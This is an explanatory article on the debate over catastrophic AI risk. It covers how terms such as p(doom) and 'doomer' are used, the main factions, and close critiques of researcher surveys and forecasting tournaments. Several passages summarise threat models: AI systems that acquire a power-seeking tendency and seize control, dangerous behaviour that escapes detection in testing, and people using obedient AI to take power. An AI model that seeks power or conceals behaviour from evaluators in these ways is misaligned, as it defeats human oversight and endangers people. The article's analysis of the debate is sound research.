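# What AI researchers and policy actors believe about catastrophic risk, and how their positions are described

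## The claims in dispute and the groups that make them

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale. Some of the field's most senior researchers take that chance seriously, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for pioneering deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with him. The heads of several companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, also take it seriously. Other researchers, investors and officials think the danger is remote, imaginary, or a distraction from harm that AI already does.

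Participants in the debate over catastrophic AI risk disagree about four separate questions: how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could come, what would cause it, and what governments should do. A person's answer to one is a poor predictor of their answers to the others. People who report on the debate often conflate these questions by sorting participants into those who fear AI and those who welcome it.

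### Four questions

A person's estimate of catastrophic risk doesn't show how much they think an action would change that risk, or what they think would be lost by taking it. In a hypothetical example, a lawyer puts the chance that AI kills everyone this century at 5 per cent and wants an international treaty to limit frontier AI, while an engineer puts it at 30 per cent and works for a company that trains the largest models. Both positions are coherent, because each person is acting on those two judgements. The lawyer thinks a treaty would cut the risk to 1 per cent, and would accept almost any economic cost for that reduction. The engineer thinks that if her company quit, rivals would build the same systems with less care and the risk would rise to 32 per cent. She also expects AI to cure most diseases if it goes well.

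Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had raised $7.3 billion for the company by the time Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reported his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI could destroy humanity. Amodei said that if it did not, things would go "really, really great".

When AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever humans can do) will arrive is a separate question from how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, but the two are easy to confuse. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said events had disproved the idea of imminent AGI. But the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said in an interview for Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case for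 concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued there that AGI at any point in the next 30 years would justify a great deal of work now.

Russell's answer is correct but incomplete, because the two questions are related. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 can reasonably hope that researchers will have learned to control it by then, and so think disaster less likely. Some of the best-known warnings also get their force from predicting rapid progress. One is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything) could lead to extinction by the mid-2030s.

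Three causes of catastrophe dominate the debate. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause destruction, for example by making a weapon. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and seize control. In an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group uses obedient AI to seize lasting power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei asks the reader to picture a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", 50 million minds each more capable than any Nobel laureate. This country might be hostile, might work for whoever hires it, including terrorists, or might belong to a dictator from the start. Amodei also warns of mass unemployment and the general upheaval of very fast change.

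The remedies for these risks differ and can conflict. Research that makes AI reliably obedient would lower the risk of a misaligned takeover, but an aspiring dictator would also want a reliably obedient system.

People who fear the same cause can also disagree about why it is dangerous. In the classic argument for misaligned takeover, developers train a system on a huge variety of tasks, and having more resources and control helps with nearly all of them. The system therefore acquires a general tendency to seek power and carries it into the real world. Once the system is capable enough, humans lose control or die. Amodei thinks people who make this argument mistake a tidy story about incentives for a proof. He says models absorb a jumble of humanlike personalities from their training text and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. His weaker claim is that systems that are intelligent, persistent,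 able to act on their own and hard to control will sometimes turn destructive, for reasons no one predicted. He therefore calls misalignment a real risk but denies that it is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles".

This disagreement matters a good deal for policy. Anyone who accepts the classic argument has reason to expect trouble from every sufficiently capable system built by current methods, and to want developers to stop building such systems. If the weaker version is right, developers may be able to find and fix faults as they go, although Amodei concedes that dangerous behaviour could arise in training and go undetected in tests.

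The debate over what governments should do has produced unusual alliances. In his January essay, Amodei wanted limited rules first, and stronger ones if evidence of concrete danger appeared. By September he was among the chief executives calling for a slowdown, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. That month Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, appeared at the same conference in Washington to demand restrictions on AI. Sanders asked for an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon also wanted slower development and a national regulator, but he wanted to cut China off from American AI technology altogether.

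### Catastrophe, extinction, disempowerment and p(doom)

"Catastrophe" has no agreed threshold, and researchers have set it anywhere from $100 billion in losses to human extinction. Axios quoted the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li on AI's "catastrophic risks to society", by which she meant misinformation, disruption to jobs, bias and loss of privacy. Hinton may mean human extinction when he uses the same adjective.

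Extinction, the clearest of the terms, means that no humans remain. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of human control over the future, which could happen without any deaths. Existential risk is the chance of either extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Philosophers have not settled on a definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sets out four broad approaches to defining existential catastrophe, only one of which defines it by extinction.

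Estimates of AI risk can vary widely depending on the word used for the outcome. A forecaster might give a 40 per cent chance that AI causes a disaster with a million deaths this century, a 15 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe, and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. These answers are consistent. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than existential catastrophe as a whole. A reporter could still accurately quote the forecaster's estimate as either "4 per cent" or "40 per cent".

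P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term in a forum comment around 2009, and it became widely known in 2023. It expresses a degree of belief, and nobody can calculate it the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire, because there is no record of past AI takeovers to count.

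Two people comparing p(doom) figures may be talking about different events. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay urging people worried about AI to drop the term, lists some of its possible meanings: the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI arrives, or shortly after superintelligence arrives. The last two are conditional. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence this century, and a 40 per cent chance that it would end in disaster, could honestly give their p(doom) as either 40 per cent or 20 per cent (0.5 × 0.4).

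A comment under the essay shows how bad the confusion can get. Alice says her p(doom) is 90 per cent, meaning disempowerment. Bob says his is 5 per cent, meaning extinction, and concludes that AI is worth the risk. But Bob also thinks disempowerment is 95 per cent likely and accepts it for the sake of progress. Alice and Bob expect nearly the same outcome and disagree about whether it is tolerable, but their p(doom) figures make it look as if their predictions differ.

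Most such estimates also include a guess about how people will respond, which makes them easy to misread. A person who thinks superintelligence would be lethal but trusts governments to stop it in time will report a low p(doom), and so will a person who thinks the whole idea is silly. The estimates still have some use, because someone at 0.1 per cent and someone at 50 per cent very probably disagree about something important, and asking for a figure brings that out quickly. But the figures don't show which event each person has in mind, what period the estimate covers, the reasons behind it, or what policy the person supports.

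### The main groups

Frontier-risk advocates argue publicly that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe and that policy should respond. They include Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Kokotajlo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expects human extinction unless development stops. Much of the money for the group's work has come from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that partly overlaps with it.

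Researchers in AI ethics put present harms first, including biased hiring software, surveillance, badly paid labour and the power of a few companies. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, is among the best known. Many in this group favour regulation as strongly as the frontier-risk advocates do, but regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* excerpts an interview in which Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argues that waiting for a threat that reaches even the most privileged implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until then.

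Some people see AI as a "normal technology," a phrase that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made popular. This group rejects both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts. It expects AI to matter in the way electricity or the internet did, and to spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few restrictions, because they expect it to cure diseases and raise living standards. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is their most prominent writer. Texas Public Radio distinguishes them from an overlapping "tech right", which includes Sacks and mainly argues that regulation would let China take the lead.

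AI companies disagree about policy. Anthropic has asked for a national transparency standard and for export controls. Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, opposes much of what Anthropic wants. Leaders of the same company can also send conflicting signals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, while its president, Greg Brockman, helped found a political fund that campaigns against advocates of regulation.

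Populist critics distrust the AI industry's power more than they fear any particular AI system. On the right, Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson talk about jobs, child safety and threats to religious and social tradition. On the left, Sanders shares the concern about corporate power and has also joined calls for a ban on superintelligence, which puts him close to the frontier-risk advocates on policy.

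Many people fit several of these groups, or none. Amodei warns of catastrophe, runs an AI company, and says he describes the benefits of AI better than some self-described accelerationists do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus persistently criticizes the industry's claims about its models but does not rule out disaster. He has written that p(doom) "is not the only thing we should be worried about", since AI could do grave damage well short of extinction.

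### The word "doomer"

The word "doomer" is older than the dispute over AI. By 2008 people were using it on internet forums about "peak oil", where members expected society to collapse as oil ran short. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon character, a gloomy man in his twenties who had given up, and by 2020 the press was writing about "climate doomers". These older senses all suggest some resignation, which fits AI campaigners badly because they campaign in the belief that the outcome can still change.

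Accelerationists did much to attach the word "doomer" to AI, using it and "decel" (short for "decelerationist") as insults for anyone who urged caution. Other critics began using "doomer" in 2023. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* accused its targets of having "no evidence and no nuance". By the following spring, the word was familiar enough for the New Yorker to pun on it in the title of *O.K., DOOMER* (Marantz, 2024), an article about the social world of people in the Bay Area who worry about AI.

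Few of the people called "doomers" accept the name. TechTarget found it more common as a pejorative than as a self-description, and Obsolete, which uses it freely, concedes that many of them would rather be called AI safety advocates. Amodei said on a podcast in July 2025 that he gets "very angry when people call me a doomer". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that in the same interview he dismissed as "nonsense" the arguments of certain "doomers" that no one can build AI safely. His January 2026 essay still applies the word to others, using "doomerism" to mean the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was posing as the reasonable man between two extremes and attacking anyone who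 spoke too plainly.

The label "AI doomer" covers very different beliefs. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer for newcomers, distinguishes the view that extinction is plausible enough to justify trade-offs from the view that it is highly probable. Yudkowsky holds the stronger view. A large part of the AI industry holds the weaker one. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* counted over 350 signatories to the 2023 extinction statement, including Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer. A politician who says "the doomers want to shut AI down" is therefore plainly wrong about Altman, though possibly right about Yudkowsky.

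### Comparing statement and description

Each case can be tested by comparing what a person said with what others said about it, and then looking at what followed. In one small example, Paul Christiano, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told a podcast that there was "maybe" about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai quoted the remark accurately in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, but the headline gave only the top of the range and left out "maybe". "Apocalypse" is a fair word for most of humanity dying, but it leaves out the takeover, which Christiano had named as the cause.

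Claims about motives are harder to check than claims about numbers. Amodei's critics, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang among them by Lichtenberg's account, have said that he thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie", and Anthropic pointed to his support for transparency rules that would also bind Anthropic. A quotation could settle whether he ever said it. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they cover. Because a person can sincerely back a rule that happens to cripple his competitors, checking this accusation requires reading the proposed rule, rather than finding a quotation, to see whom it binds, whom it exempts and what it would cost a small firm.

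Claims about the effects of misleading descriptions need the most care. A bill may fail because of a misleading description, or because of its cost, a rival bill or a governor's ambitions. The fact that the description came first is weak evidence that it caused the defeat. It would be better evidence if an official repeated the description as a reason for a decision, or if legislators amended the bill in response to it.

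## Surveys of AI researchers, from the 5 per cent headline to the 3 per cent headline

Essays and open letters show what prominent people think about catastrophic risk. Several teams have surveyed thousands of AI researchers to find out what the wider field thinks. News reports of two of these surveys seem to conflict, but both could be true of the same group, because one gives a probability and the other a share of people. In early 2024, reporters wrote that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of human extinction from AI. According to a headline in spring 2026, only 3 per cent of researchers worried about it.

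### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 5 per cent figure became famous with the 2023 round, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They gathered the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences or in one journal, found email addresses for 92 per cent of them, and wrote to about 20,000. The invitation didn't mention risk. In a pilot, many more people replied when offered $50, so the team offered it to everyone. Responses came from 2,778 people, or 15 per cent of the working addresses, and 95 per cent of them finished the survey.

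The survey had two questions that mentioned extinction. One asked respondents to assume that machines will someday be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A later question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of this question, chosen at random. The second version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added a limit of 100 years to the first.

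| Wording (2023) | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Grace and colleagues sometimes describe the last column as "at least" 10 per cent and sometimes as "greater than" 10 per cent. "At least" must be correct, because if 51 per cent had answered more than 10, the median for that question wording could not be 10.

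In the second row, the group that saw the narrower question gave the higher estimates. This is odd, because extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. No individual made this mistake, since nobody saw both versions.

Of these respondents, 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. When the team asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most hopeful for humanity, 35 per cent chose a slower pace and 39 per cent a faster one. These answers are evidence against citing the 5 per cent figure as proof that researchers want to stop.

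### Did the estimate double?

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is wrong because AI Impacts' previous round had 2,778 respondents.

The Hungarian business site Portfolio described the survey in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses, drawn from the same six venues, and about a tenth replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the team analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general wording of the question was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

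The commentator Richard Hanania notes that a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so non-experts have no consensus to trust. The estimates do vary too widely for the median of 10 per cent to represent a shared view, but it is still informative to a non-expert that half the respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more.

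The doubling of the median overstates the change. Portfolio reports that 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, pooling all three versions of the 2024 question. Pooling the three 2023 versions, weighted by the number of answers to each, gives about 47 per cent, so the share rose by only four or five points. Because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, the median jumped straight from 5 to 10 per cent when that share passed half. The mean on the general wording rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Concern probably grew, but a fall in the response rate from 15 to 10 per cent could also shift the results by a few points.

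### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) think it is a mistake to ask researchers for such probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that the AI Impacts questions treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that forecasts hide the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' opinions. They wanted researchers to describe their concerns in their own words.

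The survey drew its sample from people who had posted papers in four AI categories of the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. This group includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, as well as people who develop it. In June 2024 the team invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. Of those invited, 5.3 per cent completed it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3 per cent).

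| | AI Impacts 2023 | AI Impacts 2024 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 20,066 | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| Responses | 2,778 | 2,052 | 7,595 started, 5,318 completed |
| Analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 | 4,260 |
| Reported response rate | 15% | 10% | 7.6% |
| Analysed, as share of invitations | 14% | 8% | 4.3% |

Of the UCL respondents, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks greater. The team then asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three categories per answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and loss of jobs (7.1). About 126 people (3.4 per cent) gave answers concerning existential risk, fewer than the 5.1 per cent whose answers concerned hype.

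### One hundred invented respondents

Suppose 100 researchers answer both the AI Impacts question and the UCL question. The estimates in this table are invented, but they match the quartiles, median and mean of the December 2024 round.

| Probability of extinction or disempowerment | People | Of whom name existential risk as their main worry |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0 |
| 10% | 25 | 0 |
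| 25% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | 8 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 3 |

Ranked by size, the 50th and 51st of the 100 people's estimates are both 10 per cent, so the median is 10 per cent. The mean is 18 per cent. Three people name existential risk as their main worry, so the UCL team would report 3 per cent.

The 25 people who answer 10 per cent think there is a one in ten chance that AI will, at some point, kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control. One of them might also be nearly certain that propagandists will use AI in the next election. If the UCL team asked what worried her most, she could name propaganda, because it is close and almost sure to happen, and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten.

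Another 100 researchers could just as easily all put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and still name it as their main worry, because nothing else would be as bad. The UCL figure would then be 100 per cent and the AI Impacts median would be 1 per cent. The share of people who worry most about a risk is therefore a poor guide to how likely they think it is.

AI Impacts' own data show the same pattern. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. So people from the sample that produced the 5 per cent median put misinformation at the top of their list, much as the UCL respondents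 did with malicious use, misuse and misinformation.

Some tension between the surveys remains. The 26 people in the table who answer 25 per cent or more are hard to explain, because it is strange to see a one in four chance of losing everything and still name deepfakes as the main worry. Some may be naming a cause ("bad actors") when the result they fear is a catastrophe. Others may imagine a slow loss of control, which they would describe as a worry about jobs or corporate power. But many researchers probably have little confidence in their estimates. When AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only about a tenth said it had been a particular interest, and most of the rest were giving a figure for something they had not studied.

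### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), objects that questions framed this way promote the idea that AI threatens human existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The concern is reasonable, because a researcher who had never considered the possibility might assume, when asked for its probability, that the answer should be above zero.

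In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the survey also covers many other topics. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. She adds that the median answer stayed at 5 or 10 per cent across four wordings of the extinction question.

The median changed little between the two questions, but the mean was 16.2 per cent when respondents gave a probability for extinction or disempowerment alone and 9 per cent when they divided 100 per cent among five outcomes. If anything, the second question should have drawn higher estimates, because it told people to assume that the machines would exist. Dietterich therefore has a point about the high estimates, which seem to shrink when people must also assign probabilities to the alternatives. His objection does less to weaken the finding that a typical researcher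 puts the risk at a few per cent or more.

Some critics doubt that respondents who answer "5 per cent" mean it literally. In an earlier study by Karger and colleagues, a group of college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. AI Impacts replies that a person who means one in a million would type 0 or 1, so it is hard to see why they would type 5. It adds that respondents who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest, even though they were the most likely to have compared it with other rare disasters. This is a decent answer for AI researchers, who are used to numbers, but it would be a weak one for a poll of the public.

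The researchers' other forecasts don't inspire much confidence. In 2023 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give even odds that machines would be able to do every *job* until 2116. A job is made of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The median respondent also saw only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after it could beat them at everything, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found absurd. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, and lists their inconsistency first among the survey's weaknesses. She defends publishing them because people used to assume that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, and even rough guesses are enough to refute that.

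### Who answered

Selection effects are the more familiar complaint. If people who fear AI are keener to take part in surveys about it, the results will overstate the fear in the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how large this distortion can be. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject answered a version of the AI Impacts question before it began, and their median answer was about 50 per cent. The wording differed a little from the AI Impacts survey and two years had passed, but most of the gap between the two results probably comes from who turned up.

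In a forum discussion of AI Impacts' *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered how far response bias could have skewed the results. About 40 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extinction-like outcome. If researchers with that view were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up about 20 per cent of the field, still a large share for a view that many people consider fringe. Christiano found a threefold difference implausibly large, because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI.

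AI Impacts ran several checks of its own for bias in who responded. Few people quit partway through, and more would have if the questions on extinction had annoyed them. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only a tenth of the field surveyed. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher estimates of the risk. The most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who had given advanced AI little or very little thought. They had no strong motive to take part, and their median estimate was also 5 per cent.

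That last check shows that a bloc of strongly worried researchers did not produce the median, but it relies on respondents who said they had discussed the subject a few times at most. Their estimates, though good evidence of what researchers believe, are therefore weak evidence of what will happen.

The UCL team mentions that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and Grace and colleagues list Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, among their funders. Grace replies that she has little reason to please anyone because money for such work has been easy to find, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The exact questions and the anonymised data are public, which is a better safeguard than her assurance.

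Grace's most important concession is that nobody can tell how much of a 10 per cent answer refers to everyone dying, because the question combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". She thinks the share may be low, since respondents' written comments often mention other outcomes. She warns that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead people.

### How UCL counted the worries

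The UCL figure of 3.4 per cent depends on how the team divided answers into categories. It covers only the existential risk category, which is separate from "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0 per cent), "safety" (1.6 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent). One respondent in the disempowerment category foresaw the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is close to the wording of the AI Impacts question. The team put an answer saying that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety" in the safety category.

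The five categories add up to 12.0 per cent. The true share of respondents must be lower, because one answer could fall into several categories and some answers have little to do with catastrophe, such as one that reads, in full, "I think the most interesting one is AGI." A fair summary is that between 3 and 12 per cent of respondents named something like loss of control or extinction as their main worry. Twelve per cent would be slightly more than the largest single category in the table.

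O'Donovan and colleagues do combine categories elsewhere, adding together malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use to report that nearly a quarter of answers concerned how people use AI. If they had also combined the categories about advanced AI, "only 3 per cent" would have been harder to claim. Their broader point, that most researchers asked for one worry name something people do with AI, would still hold.

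The team infers from this that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and not as a potential superintelligence. Some answers support this directly. One respondent wrote of not fearing a rogue superintelligence, only people using much "more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit. But 51 per cent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24 per cent disagreed. The team did not define the term, so some of the 51 per cent may have had something modest in mind. Even so, it is hard to describe a group as seeing AI as normal technology when half of it thinks artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Respondents who worry most about who will own AI could still expect it to become superintelligent.

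AI Impacts, working from an earlier account of the results, criticises the UCL survey for its low response rate, for reporting no effort to measure bias in who replied, and for excluding a fifth of the completed surveys. It also calls the choice of people to invite opaque. The 2026 paper answers that last criticism by explaining the sampling clearly, and it attributes the exclusions partly to missing consent, but the other criticisms still hold. The researchers sent reminders but offered no payment, and about one in twenty of the people invited replied. O’Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field, but they don't estimate which way this biases the results.

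The UCL team's claim that probability questions reveal little about the diversity of views is also too strong. Grace and colleagues found that 64 per cent of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. They also published the full spread of answers, though reporters mostly cited the median.

### From the tables to the headlines

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened with a 5 per cent chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". It left out disempowerment, which the survey question had included. It also presented the median as what "researchers say", although two in five of them gave at least 10 per cent. The question that mentioned losing control produced a median of 10 per cent, not 5. IFLScience kept the full wording of the question but called the 5 per cent a mean, when the mean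 was 16.2.

Grace herself has used loose language. She told New Scientist that most researchers "don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity", a comment the Washington Examiner repeated in *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. "Destroys" could loosely include disempowerment, but few readers would take it that way.

Coverage of the UCL result also lost detail, but in the opposite direction. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote that only 3 per cent of researchers "prioritise" existential risks. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) turned this into a claim about how many worry at all, which the UCL team never asked. Similarly, 7 per cent of answers were about jobs, but that doesn't show that 93 per cent of researchers don't care about unemployment.

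L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) appeared in September, the same month as the new AI Impacts results. The newspaper's figure came from one man, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, but a reader could easily confuse it with the survey's median, which was also 10 per cent. Hubinger had posted that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. His estimate is much more alarming than the survey's median because it leaves out disempowerment and covers only ten years.

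The summary above the article then credited the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the deadline to "this decade". That deadline came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company. Coxon said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but the article quotes no probability from him, and the estimate in the summary came from another man.

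### Ambivalent scientists and smaller polls

Other surveys suggest that many researchers are both hopeful and worried. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 41 per cent were ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. Another 21 per cent of the scientists were positive and about 10 per cent were sceptical. A headline could accurately report either that the ambivalent scientists see high risks or that they see high benefits.

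Two further surveys from 2025 covered what researchers want. Pew Research Center questioned 1,013 AI experts and found them more optimistic than the public, but just as keen on more regulation. Of 475 respondents to an AAAI survey, 77 per cent would prioritise an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, and 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Neither survey asked for the probability of a catastrophe, so their results can't resolve whether the typical answer should be 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

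An older survey, from 2022, did specify how severe the harm had to be. Of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36 per cent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Those who disagreed might still have put the chance at 1 or 2 per cent and judged that too low to count as plausible.

All of these surveys are old for such a fast-moving field. The UCL team and AI Impacts both collected their data in 2024, well over a year before publishing it. The news site Cybernews ran a more recent poll in early October 2026, but only 103 researchers took part. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), almost 40 per cent of them wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic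 risk*, reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. He was probably writing about the same poll. If so, the difference between the two figures would be the respondents who wanted to stop development.

With only 103 respondents, the 40 per cent result would have a margin of error of nearly ten points either way even if they were a random sample of researchers. The difference from the 35 per cent who preferred slower progress in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of a trend. The other answers resemble those of the larger surveys. Nearly half of respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, but 30 per cent found it very plausible, and another 33 per cent somewhat plausible, that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech, most saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society.

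Most of this research includes very few of the people who build the largest models. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts team thinks they are under-represented in its 2024 sample, because the leading companies now publish less at the venues where the team finds names. Only nine of the 272 AI risk experts in the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) worked for a frontier AI company.

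It is unclear which way their absence skews the results. The UCL team found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI, but "firms" includes any company that employs someone who writes AI papers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier companies, in which the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI's abilities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

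## Forecasting tournaments and joint papers by opponents

Most of the researchers whom AI Impacts asked about extinction were estimating the likelihood of something they had barely studied. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried to get more considered answers by having people who disagree debate each other and recording whether their estimates change. Other people who disagree have written an essay together to look for common ground. In both efforts, participants agreed on a lot about the next few years and much less about the decades after that.

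### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts in AI or other fields relevant to global threats, and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting contests. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores in 2024 to human extinction by 2100. Participants forecast alone and in groups, and the institute offered rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

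The blogger Scott Alexander described the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and together they would converge on good estimates. On most of the risks they did not, and AI divided them more than any other threat, according to Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?*

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
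|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% (all experts) | 1% |
| Any cause kills at least 10% of people within five years | 20% (all experts) | about 9% |

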